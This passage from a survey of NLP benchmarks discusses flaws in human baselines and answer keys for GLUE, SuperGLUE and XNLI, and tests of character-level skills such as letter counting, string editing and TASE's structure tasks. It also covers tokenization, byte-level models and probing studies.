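The alternative to translating test items is to write them in the language itself. For the Basque dataset *XNLIeu*, Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024) machine-translated XNLI and had professionals correct the result. They also asked Basque speakers to write three hypotheses for each of 207 sentences from recent Basque news, and told them to avoid familiar cues, such as a negation in every contradiction. In the translated data, the word "ez" ("no" or "not") makes up 1.61% of the words in contradictions and 0.33% of those in neutral hypotheses. In the data written in Basque, the figures are 0.45% and 0.37%.

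Fine-tuned models scored about 10 points lower on average on the native items, and the best one fell from 83.8% to 76.4%. Three prompted models, which had no NLI training data to learn the cues from, scored about 50% on both sets. This is consistent with the fine-tuned models having relied on cues. But the native items also contain more references to Basque culture and come from different sources, and Heredia and colleagues did not test these factors separately.

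### Where the human baselines come from

Human baselines on SuperGLUE usually come from only a sample of the items that systems are tested on. Declerck and colleagues found this for seven of the ten tasks, counting the two diagnostic sets. On BoolQ, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions and scored 89.0%. With 100 questions, that score has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the best system's score of 92.4% is only slightly more than one standard error higher.

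The rules for combining people's answers differ as well. For most tasks, the human score comes from a majority vote among several annotators. For WiC, the task of comparing word senses, it is the average of individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. Suppose that each person is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority of five would then be right with probability

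0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

The same people could score 80% under one rule and 94% under the other. In practice, people tend to get the same items wrong, so the difference would be smaller.

Pay for the human baselines ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the tasks that SuperGLUE's own designers tested, and nobody reported it for MultiRC. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores, which is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally. Workers on the designers' tasks also practised on only 30 examples, while a system for BoolQ is fine-tuned on more than 9,000, enough to learn annotators' habits that have little to do with reading.

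### Faulty answers and scores above the human level

Those habits matter most where the answer key is wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "yes" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad. One question in MultiRC is how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died, and the passage gives his age as 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct, but "81" and "80" as incorrect.

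A careful reader would not match the answer key on the Gurlitt question, but a system that accepted phrases and rejected bare numbers would match it on all four answers without reading the passage. Each such item gives the system a point that people miss, which can offset a real misreading elsewhere. A system can therefore score above the human baseline and still fail every question of some particular kind.

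Declerck and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common errors are. A few of their objections are also doubtful. For example, they see no evidence for the key's answer that a redback spider's bite can kill, but according to the passage, nobody has died of one since an antivenom was introduced, which suggests that people did before.

They also gave six WiC items to 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. The majority agreed with the answer key on only three. For instance, 18 people thought that "picture" had the same meaning in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" as in "no clear picture of himself", while the key treats the meanings as different. These were selected items, but they show that an attentive person can lose points on WiC without misunderstanding either sentence.

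In a more systematic study of GLUE, which Declerck and colleagues summarise, Nangia and Bowman (2019) looked separately at items on which all five annotators agreed. The gap between people and systems was, on average, more than three points wider on these items. On some tasks, the systems did worse on the unanimous items than on the full test set, even though the unanimous items should have been clearer. This suggests that the systems had learned peculiarities of the data that helped them on faulty or ambiguous items.

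### When a hundred people disagree

An answer that differs from a defensible answer key is not always a mistake. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new judgements per item. Its SNLI and MNLI data consist of 3,113 development items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. To exclude careless workers, they tested workers on easy items before the task and mixed more easy items into it.

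The new majority chose a different label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. In another item, someone glides at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

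Such splits are largely reproducible. For 200 items from each dataset, Nie and colleagues collected judgements from another 100 people and compared the two groups' judgements using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The distance between the groups was 0.07 on the MNLI items. The distance between people's choices and the probabilities that models gave the three labels was 0.31 to 0.32. Giving every label a probability of one third would have produced a slightly smaller distance, 0.30.

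The models, which included BERT and RoBERTa, were right on about 90% of the items people agreed on most and about 50% of those they agreed on least. Many of the remaining errors on MNLI are therefore on items that people also disagree about. A system that gains a point on such items may have matched a narrow majority by luck. Researchers still use the data, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a paper on aligning large language models when labels are ambiguous.

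### What label errors hide

Nie and colleagues changed the labels of 5.1% of MNLI's development set. That much doubt about the labels is enough to hide a model's complete failure on a rare construction. Once scores come within a few points of the ceiling, developers often attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move on to harder tests.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in the datasets it examined are wrong, and finds that correcting them can raise a large language model's measured performance by up to 15%. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks by manually inspecting every question that at least one of several models got wrong. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after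 cleaning.

On a sample of Winograd problems, the type of pronoun puzzle used in GLUE's WNLI and SuperGLUE's WSC, the error figure fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. Nearly all of these errors were the models' own. In one problem, stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. These were leading models in January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They do show that a benchmark's last few errors are not always due to bad labels, and that the right explanation varies between benchmarks.

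An audit alone does not reveal which skill a model lacks. Relabelling XNLI's Urdu items shows that a model's Urdu score is unreliable, but not whether the model can handle Urdu negation. To identify a specific weakness, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the data, then read the models' remaining wrong answers and noticed that some models had trouble with questions about which of two events happened second. They then generated new questions of this form. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small failed more than 85% of them, typically by naming the first event.

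## Tests of spelling, counting letters and editing strings

A model can understand a sentence about strawberries and still miscount the r's in "strawberry". The tokenizer turns the word into one or more numbers before the model receives it. The model can learn the word's meaning from the words that appear near it, but the numbers do not contain its spelling. Some researchers have built benchmarks that test this weakness directly, and others have tried to remove it.

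### From "strawberry" to token numbers

Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. The resulting vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which the model receives as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, has a single token for the word when a space comes before it. According to *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4o receives the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" as 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830 and 30, where 101830 represents "strawberry".

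A token's number is only its place in a list, so renumbering the whole vocabulary before training would leave the model just as good. The model uses the number to look up a vector, which training adjusts to help predict the surrounding text. To count the r's in "strawberry" from GPT-4's three tokens, a model must have learned that "str" contains one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and then add them up. With GPT-4o's single token, it must have learned either the count for the whole word or its spelling, from which it could work out the count.

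Training text contains many direct and indirect clues to spelling. Commenters on *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* point out that " STRAWBERRY" in capitals is four tokens, and that a model learns to treat it as the same word as "strawberry". It also learns that "strawbery" is a typo for "strawberry". Each match is evidence about the letters in token 101830, "strawberry". One commenter compares the model to a person who has to spell a word after hearing it, and who usually knows the letters without seeing them.

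One word can have many tokens, so the clues to its spelling are divided among them. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) list versions of "strawberry" with different capitalization and preceding punctuation, for which GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens. "Apple" has 11 entries of its own in the vocabulary, counting versions with capitals or a space. A model has to learn the spelling of each entry separately.

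### Why sentence classification does not expose the gap

For most purposes, a model benefits from ignoring how the tokenizer split a word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) artificially split words that are normally a single token, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Inside the models tested, the representation of the last piece came to resemble that of the whole word. When the words had typos instead, the models still matched about 40% of them with the originals.

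Paraphrase and entailment tasks reward a model for relating meanings. A model can recognize that "I bought strawberries" entails "I bought fruit" whether the tokenizer represents "strawberries" as one token or three. Suppose a tokenizer gave every English word a single number, so that the numbers for "berry" and "strawberry" were unrelated. A model trained on its output could still learn which words occur together and in what order. That is enough for nearly everything in GLUE, so the model's score would not show that it could not spell.

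### LMentry, CUTE and CWUM

The first benchmarks for these skills used tasks that a child could do. According to *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), LMentry (2023) includes a few letter tasks, mostly about the first or last letter of a word. CUTE (2024) also asks models to edit words, for example by adding an "l" after every "t" in "little" to get "litltlle". It includes the same operations on whole words, such as swapping "is" and "fun" in "It is fun", so testers can check whether a model has understood the instruction. CWUM (2024) has editing tasks in both English and Chinese.

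According to Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) in *Character Information in Language Models*, CUTE's main result was that models could often spell a word but failed to use the spelling when they had to change the word. CUTE's words are mostly common ones that are a single token, which limits what it can show about how splitting a word into tokens affects errors.

### CharBench: counting letters and finding their positions

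To study that question, Uzan and Pinter sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection, balanced by length. They used four question templates whose answers a short program can compute. They tested seven models, all released in 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B.

| Task | Example | Answer | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
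| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi" | 4 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon" | 5 | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | "e" in "cheese" | 2 | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | "n" in "cinnamon" | 7 | 63.1% | 32.4% |

Counting a letter, as in the well-known question of how many r's are in "strawberry", was the easiest task. The models did much worse at locating a letter. They were instructed to give only the final number, so they could not write out the word first. The scores therefore measure what models of that period could do in one step.

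Uzan and Pinter then correlated each model's right and wrong answers with properties of the word. A negative correlation means accuracy falls as the property increases.

| Property | Counting a letter, average | Counting a letter, GPT-4o | First position, GPT-4o | Last position, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
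| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Average letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Length of the token with the letter | – | – | −0.25 | −0.26 |

In six of the seven models, counting errors depended mostly on how many times the letter occurred and hardly at all on the number of tokens. The relationship is not strong. For GPT-4o, the correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in its answers (0.34² ≈ 0.12).

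One possible reason is that models guess a likely answer when they can't count reliably. Most letters in a short word occur once, so "1" is a good guess, but it is too low whenever the letter repeats. The models in CharBench did tend to undercount. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models on a counting task where guessing gets 33% right, and none did much better than that. Versions of Gemma and Qwen answered "1" most of the time, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Mistral-7B's 71.7% on CharBench's counting task may therefore depend a good deal on how often the correct answer is "1".

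The task of counting different letters shows a similar pattern. Four of the models were far more accurate on words whose letters mostly differ, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.67. A model that counted every letter, including repeats, would be right only on words with no repeated letters, where the answer equals the word's length.

When GPT-4o was asked for a letter's position in a word, the best predictor of its errors was the length of the token containing the letter. Uzan and Pinter conclude that long tokens obscure where letters are. This fits GPT-4o better than the weaker models, three of which showed almost no such effect when asked for a letter's last position. Those three did best when the letter was near the end of the word, as they would if they tended to guess high numbers.

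### SyntaxBench: near-perfect scores and near-total failure

The models in CharBench are at least two years old. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Five of its six tasks use both English words and random strings of the same lengths, such as "xqfb". Five of the models ran in a thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives their combined accuracy with four solved examples in the input.

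| Task | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma4-31B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Nemotron-Cascade-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a string contains a letter | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Give the length of a string | 97.2 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Pick the longest of several strings | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 96.5 | 69.0 |
| Recognise a palindrome | 99.4 | 93.2 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| Give the edit distance of two strings | 89.0 | 39.5 | 37.5 | 29.8 | 34.2 |
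| Extract text by position | 6.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Macro-average | 81.8 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 64.8 |

The edit distance is the smallest number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. For "berry" and "merry" it is 1. Only GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, computed it well. Qwen3.6-27B gave the right length for all 400 strings but the right edit distance for fewer than a third of the pairs. Character-level ability is therefore more than one skill, and the macro-average again hides the difference. GPT-OSS-20B nearly fails at extraction, which lowers its overall figure to 81.8, although it averages 96.8 on the other five tasks.

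In the extraction task, a model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and must return the text between two character positions, such as 1,204 and 1,219. The best model with four examples scored 6.75%, and it scored 7.4% with none. Larni and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of counting characters over a long text.

The limit on response length may also have contributed. A model could number every character as it goes, but that takes at least two tokens per character, or about 7,200 tokens for a random document of average length (3,593 characters). The models could write at most 8,192 tokens in thinking mode, which leaves little room for such a count, and 2,048 otherwise, which is too few. Larni and colleagues considered these limits sufficient. People would also find the task tedious and soon lose count, so a failure here is weaker evidence of a basic gap than miscounting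 the letters in a word.

### Is tokenization to blame?

SyntaxBench appears to contradict CharBench on this point. Without thinking or solved examples, the models gave the correct length for 97.7% of English words that are a single token, but for only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. In thinking mode, the drop was from 100% to 75%. Larni and colleagues attribute these drops to the tokenizer.

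The two benchmarks test different things, however. CharBench's counting task concerns one letter, so a model can ignore every piece of the word that lacks it. To find the word's total length, the model has to count the letters in every piece correctly. Gemma4-31B counted 11 letters in the 10-letter word "undeclared", which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

Words with more tokens are also longer, so the drop from 97.7% to 46.2% could come from length, tokens or both. English words in SyntaxBench average about 3.2 letters per token, so a six-token word might have 19 letters, while CharBench stops at 10. If each token had the same error rate as a single-token word and the errors were independent, a model would still get a six-token word right 0.977⁶ ≈ 87% of the time. So either the tokens in rare words are harder than common whole words, or adding up many tokens causes additional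 errors.

Larni and colleagues also report that random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens. This comparison has a similar problem, because the random strings are shorter. They average only 1.9 letters per token, so a four-token random string has about 8 letters, while a four-token English word has about 13.

Their matched strings give better evidence, because each random string is exactly as long as an English word. With four examples and no thinking, Qwen3.5-9B got the length right for 79.0% of the English words and 97.0% of the random strings, and Qwen3.5-27B for 91.5% and 100%. Random strings were harder only for the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, which suggests that unfamiliar text is not the main difficulty. A tokenizer has few long tokens that match random letters, so it splits random strings into short pieces, whose lengths a model can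 learn more easily. Across all tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons between English and random text showed a clear difference, and random text was easier in 23 of them.

Together, the two studies suggest that the number of tokens in a word is a poor measure of its difficulty. A word split into many tokens can be easy if the tokens are short. The number of letters in a single token seems to matter more, especially when the answer depends on length or position.

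### Models that read bytes

A more direct test of the tokenizer's role is to train a model without one. Byte-level models receive text as bytes, the units in which computers store it, and in plain English each letter is one byte. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of byte and token models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on about the same amount of text. They then fine-tuned both on tasks like those in CUTE, so unfamiliar instructions cannot explain the difference in their results.

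The largest token model averaged 80.8 on CUTE and the largest byte model averaged 99.9. The token model's average includes five whole-word tasks, on which it scored between 98 and 100, and seven tasks that use random strings. The table shows the seven letter tasks separately. Wang, Luo and colleagues rescaled the containment task's scores so that guessing gets 0.

| Task | Token model, real words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, real words |
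|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Join spaced-out letters into a word | 82.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Delete a letter | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Substitute a letter | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Insert a letter | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Swap two letters | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

On real words, the token model averaged only 52.1. It could swap letters in nine out of ten random strings, so it had learned the operation, but it succeeded on fewer than one in five real words. The byte model did equally well on random strings and real words, so real words are not inherently harder to edit. This is the strongest evidence here that tokens cause the difficulty, but it comes from small models, and larger ones may learn the spelling of their tokens much better. The token model's score for swapping letters in real words rose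 from 4.0 at 200 million parameters to 18.0 at 3 billion.

Byte models need more computation than token models because their input is about four times as long. When Wang, Luo and colleagues compared the two with equal numbers of parameters, the byte models predicted text better and averaged slightly higher on 21 question-answering tasks (58.6 against 56.8 at the largest size). With equal amounts of computation, the token models predicted text better. A developer who cares mainly about ordinary text therefore has little reason to use the extra computation for better spelling.

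### Adding the spelling to the token

Rabe and colleagues tried a cheaper approach that keeps the tokenizer. Their "spelling bee" embedding is the mean of two vectors, the usual one for the token and one built from its letters:

*e* = ½ (*e*_token + *e*_letters).

The second vector is a scaled sum of vectors for the token's first 16 bytes, each adjusted to show the byte's position. It adds negligible computation. The researchers trained models of up to about 800 million parameters with and without this vector and tested the largest pair on 5,000 spelling questions. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting a letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position.

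Neither model reversed any word correctly. They usually repeated the word in its normal order, writing "wheat" instead of "taehw". Having the letters in the input is therefore not enough for a model to edit them, at least if the model is small and has not been trained on such edits. The byte models were fine-tuned on such edits and the spelling bee models were not, so the two studies do not show which remedy works better.

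Developers have already solved a related problem in how tokenizers split numbers. Older tokenizers gave a common number like 2020 its own token and split others unpredictably, so GPT-3 had to learn a separate fact for almost every sum. Newer ones split numbers into pieces of a fixed length, often one or three digits, which made arithmetic much easier, according to *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*. There is no equally simple fix for words, because splitting them all into letters would make the input as long as a byte model's.

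### What models represent about letters

A model may have the relevant information and still answer wrongly. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of a word from the model's internal vectors. Acharya and colleagues probed 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the vectors for a word in a sentence without a question to those just before the model answers a question about the word's letters. They tested each probe on words left out of its training data, and counted only its improvement over a prediction from basic facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains.

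In all 16 models, the word's own tokens contained information about its first, last and most frequent letter. About 70% of this information was already in the vector that the model looks up for each token. Acharya and colleagues cite earlier work in which these vectors were enough to spell up to a third of the vocabularies of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

Asking the question added a second signal in the later layers, and only this signal grew reliably with model size. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the probe for the last letter beat the baseline by 31 points on the word's own tokens and by 26 points at the answer position. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it beat the baseline by 34 points on the word's tokens and by 43 at the answer position. Larger models therefore seem to assemble or reorganise information about letters when a question requires it, although Acharya and colleagues leave open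 how they do so.

For word length, however, the probe found no usable information on the word's own tokens, but it beat the baseline by 38 points at the answer position when the input included three solved examples. A model apparently has to work out a word's length when asked, which may be one reason SyntaxBench's length task is so sensitive to how a word is split.

Probes can also mislead. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that models represent a correct letter count in early layers and suppress it later. It leaves out a control for memorised words, and Acharya and colleagues did not accept its reason for doing so. In their own study, counting tasks gave no signal above the baseline until the researchers redesigned the questions to remove clues such as word length. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it to answer.

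### Can a transformer count at all?

Some of the difficulty could lie in counting itself, whatever the tokenizer does. Gilad Yehudai and colleagues studied this mathematically in 2024, in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* The basic idea is easiest to see for a word that is already spelled out, with one token per letter. Suppose that the word has *n* letters, that letter *a* occurs *c*ₐ times and that its vector is *v*ₐ. An attention head that gives all positions equal weight produces their average:

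(1/*n*) Σₐ *c*ₐ*v*ₐ.

If the letter vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the dot product of this average with the vector for "r" is *c*ᵣ/*n*, because the other letters contribute zero. For "strawberry" that is 3/10, and multiplying by the word's length, 10, gives 3.

The method needs at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens, because a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* vectors at right angles. With more tokens than that, the vectors overlap and other tokens distort the count. This limit matters when counting arbitrary words in a long text, where the vocabulary may have 100,000 entries. But English has only 26 letters, and even the small models of Rabe and colleagues use vectors with up to 1,536 dimensions. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a model to fail at counting letters in a short word once it has spelled the word out.

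### Spelling out, reasoning and running code

Writing out the letters helped even an old model, GPT-3.5. A commenter on *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* told it to put each letter of "strawberry" on its own line and keep a running count of the r's. It counted the first r beside the "a", one line too late, but ended with the correct total of 3. Each letter on its own line is a separate token, so the model no longer had to recall the count.

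A thinking mode lets a model do this without being asked, but it does not always help. In *SyntaxBench*, Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on the four easiest tasks. With four solved examples in the prompt, thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%, mainly because the model rejected more real palindromes. With no examples, thinking raised its score from 91.9% to 95.5%. The effect of thinking therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

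A model that can write and run code can avoid the problem. A one-line Python program counts the r's in any word without error, so the model only has to recognise that it should use one. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* complained that users still had to request this in 2024. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary program functions for edit distances and text positions. A correct answer obtained this way shows that the whole system is reliable, but not whether the model knows the spelling.

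### The strongest models of 2026

The strawberry question is no longer a useful test. In March 2026, Barolo described the failure as something language models did "until recently". Rabe and colleagues found in November 2025 that the leading chatbots answered the question correctly when asked directly, but that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on small variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r or a made-up word. Rabe and colleagues chose these examples by hand from a few attempts, so they report no error rate, and the models are now a year old.

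They also suspect that developers trained some models specifically on the strawberry question. A memorised answer does not carry over to another word, so this would explain why a model could pass that question and fail a close variant. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) points out that a person who has learned to count one letter can count any other.

Neither CharBench nor SyntaxBench tested the strongest proprietary models of late 2026. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single graphics card, gave the correct length for all 400 strings in SyntaxBench when it could reason before answering, so much stronger models are unlikely to do worse on short words. This inference is less safe for edit distance, where models of similar size scored from 30% to 89%, and it does not extend to finding a position in a long document without code.

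The closest recent results for leading models come from *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), which tests related knowledge. It tested 119 models on 137 questions about the English that children learn in their first school years, including phonics, the link between letters and sounds. The leading models scored above 90%, even though the designers had removed 217 of 377 candidate questions because all ten models in a trial answered them correctly. A typical phonics question, from the benchmark's Kiswahili version, asks how many consonant sounds the letters "dh" stand for in "fedha" (the answer is one). A model can know this from teaching materials without being able to count or rearrange the letters in an unfamiliar word.

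Testing how well a current model handles letters requires new strings, including misspellings and invented words, because the familiar examples are all over the web. The result also depends heavily on how the model is allowed to answer. The same model may fail when it must answer with only a number, succeed when it can spell the word out, and make no errors when it can run code.

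## Tests of the structure of words and sentences

Written language has other kinds of structure besides spelling. Many Chinese characters consist of simpler parts, Korean writers group letters into syllable blocks, and the words of any sentence form phrases. In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that GLUE, SuperGLUE and XNLI overlook tasks that require a model to manipulate text directly or analyse its structure. The benchmarks' task lists support this claim, since a model can complete all three without taking a word apart, and only one task, CoLA, is specifically about grammar.

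TASE fills part of this gap. None of its ten tasks requires a model to analyze the grammar of a sentence, although its abstract mentions "syntactic structure parsing". Other researchers have tested grammatical analysis with sentence pairs, syntax trees and puzzles from linguistics competitions.

### The ten tasks in TASE

TASE (Token Awareness and Structured Evaluation) has ten tasks and covers English, Chinese and Korean. Five of the tasks treat a text as a sequence of units, which are words in English and characters in Chinese and Korean. Zhao and colleagues call these units tokens, although a tokenizer may divide the text differently. The other five mostly concern the internal structure of a unit. The table gives an example of each task, with the accuracy of people and of two OpenAI models released in April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3. Of the two, only o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers.

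| Task | Example | People | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rows of units** | | | | |
| Count a word in a text | how often "homeland" appears | 89.06 | 96.37 | 58.17 |
| Count words, or write an exact number | a sentence about climate with exactly 37 words | 98.17 | 93.67 | 20.27 |
| Find the difference between two shuffled lists | "he good Although almost started" and "only almost he good started Although" | 92.89 | 55.87 | 16.03 |
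| Sort three texts by length | texts of 22, 20 and 18 words | 96.06 | 89.83 | 24.70 |
| Reorder words so that no old neighbours touch | "OL with classic straight leg" | 92.67 | 31.60 | 0.17 |
| **Inside a unit** | | | | |
| Count a component | how often 合 occurs in 盒答鸽拿操 (four times) | 98.17 | 75.47 | 49.29 |
| Split a unit or put it together | 究 consists of 穴 and 九 | 97.56 | 85.17 | 52.77 |
| Read a character drawn as a grid | 16 rows of 16 zeros and ones | 95.61 | 26.95 | 5.90 |
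| Solve a riddle about form | "Fixing chain etc on wheel finally is complex (9)" | 46.33 | 52.17 | 22.47 |
| Restore disguised text | a word with look-alike letters from other alphabets | 85.94 | 48.87 | 24.03 |
| **Average** | | **89.24** | **65.60** | **27.38** |

In the reordering example, "with straight OL classic leg" is a correct answer. Writing the words in even positions first, then those in odd positions, works for any list of four or more different words. Repeated words make the task harder, because a word like "the" may have many original neighbours that it can't be placed beside.

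Splitting a unit tests something different in each language. The Korean block 쇽 combines the consonant ㅅ, the vowel ㅛ and the final consonant ㄱ, and anyone who knows the letters can build other blocks in the same way. Chinese has no such general rule, so a reader has to know that 究 consists of 穴 ("cave") and 九 ("nine"). Claude 3.7 Sonnet split 究 into 小 ("small") and 糸 ("thread"), neither of which is in the character. In English, the task cuts words at arbitrary points, such as "irritation" into "irrit", "ati" and "on", so it tests spelling more than knowledge of roots and endings.

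Programs generated nearly all of the roughly 35,900 items. For the human baseline, Zhao and colleagues recruited three university-educated native speakers per language, none of them specialists, and sampled 200 questions for each type of task.

To check this sample, they compared people's accuracy on the 200 questions with the best models' accuracy on the full set, found no significant difference, and concluded that the sample was adequate. Taken literally, the lack of a difference would mean that people and models did equally well, which contradicts the main result.

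### Scores in mid-2025

People averaged 89.24%, and o3, the best of more than 30 models, averaged 65.60%. DeepSeek-R1 came next with 50.22%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 49.94%. These models are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

Three models, including o3, were better than people at counting how often a word appears, and o3 was also better at riddles. People solved fewer than half of the riddles, although Zhao and colleagues describe human accuracy as near-perfect. Some riddles may be unfair, because a program checks answers against a key and can mark a reasonable answer wrong. For example, one Korean riddle gives the topic "Education" and the initial consonants ㅅㅎ, which fit both *suhak* (mathematics) and *siheom* (exam).

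Another table gives o3 an average of 74.55% across the three languages, nine points above its average across the ten tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeat both figures without explanation in the version published at AAAI, a major AI conference. Most of the gap seems to come from how they averaged. The grid task belongs to no single language, and two other tasks have two parts each. Leaving out the grids and counting every part separately gives eleven scores. For people, their mean is 90.23%, exactly the figure in the language table. For o3, the same calculation gives

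(655.97 − 26.95 + 93.67 + 85.17) / 11 ≈ 73.4,

where 655.97 is the sum of its ten task scores. That leaves a difference of about one point unexplained. There are other inconsistencies as well. The appendix says that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.67% on the grid task, while the main table has 19.06%.

In English, o3 scored 86.71%, compared with 69.12% in Chinese and 67.83% in Korean. This order holds for only 18 of the 31 models in Zhao and colleagues' table, although they describe it as consistent across all models. Six models, all from Chinese companies, did better in Chinese than in English, and seven others did better in Korean than in Chinese.

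The tasks also differ between languages, which makes the comparison less meaningful. Restoring disguised text means recovering a single word in English, a whole sentence in Chinese and a number in Korean. XNLI's translated items also have faults, but their content is similar across languages.

### Causes other than the tokenizer

Zhao and colleagues take the low scores on structure as support for "tokenizer blindness", the hypothesis that models fail because the tokenizer hides the characters inside each token. This plausibly explains errors in counting components or restoring look-alike letters. But o3 was right 85.17% of the time when it had to split or assemble units and only 31.60% of the time when it had to reorder them, and reordering does not require looking inside a word.

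Reordering is hard for other reasons. The lists have between 5 and 254 words, and a model must use every word and check each new pair against the original order. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model handled each word correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a 100-word list right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Length matters just as much when models are asked to write a sentence with an exact number of words. Averaged over all models, accuracy was above 60% for requests of fewer than 10 words and below 10% for requests of more than 75, though o3 stayed between 80% and 100% at every length. Common English words are usually single tokens, so the fact that tokenization hides the letters within words cannot explain why longer sentences are so much harder.

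The grids pose a different problem, because a model receives 256 digits in a row instead of the picture a person sees. The cell directly below another comes 16 places later. A tokenizer can make this worse by merging several digits into one token, but the task would be hard even if every digit were its own token. On average, the models identified 27.7% of the digits shown in the grids, 1.8% of the Chinese characters and 0.1% of the Korean syllables. The easiest character was "1", which they recognised 88% of the time.

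Models also had to say which of seven kinds of character a grid showed. They were right for 68.1% of punctuation marks and other symbols, but for only 9.4% of Chinese characters and 3.9% of Korean syllables. Random guessing would get about 14%. The models probably tended to answer "symbol" when they could not read the shape. The human score of 95.61% is also hard to interpret, because the set mixes several scripts and few English speakers can name a Korean syllable.

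The models in TASE differ in size, training data and developer as well as tokenizer. A proper test of the tokenizer would compare models that are otherwise the same, as the byte-model experiments did for editing letters. *TokSuite* (2025) introduces models built to isolate the effect of tokenizer choice. According to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), that effect is hard to predict from any one property of a tokenizer. On one English benchmark, TokSuite models scored between 36.1% and 82.3%, and the model that reads bytes scored 78.2%, so smaller units did not give the best result. But that benchmark does not test the skills in TASE.

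### Training a model on the tasks

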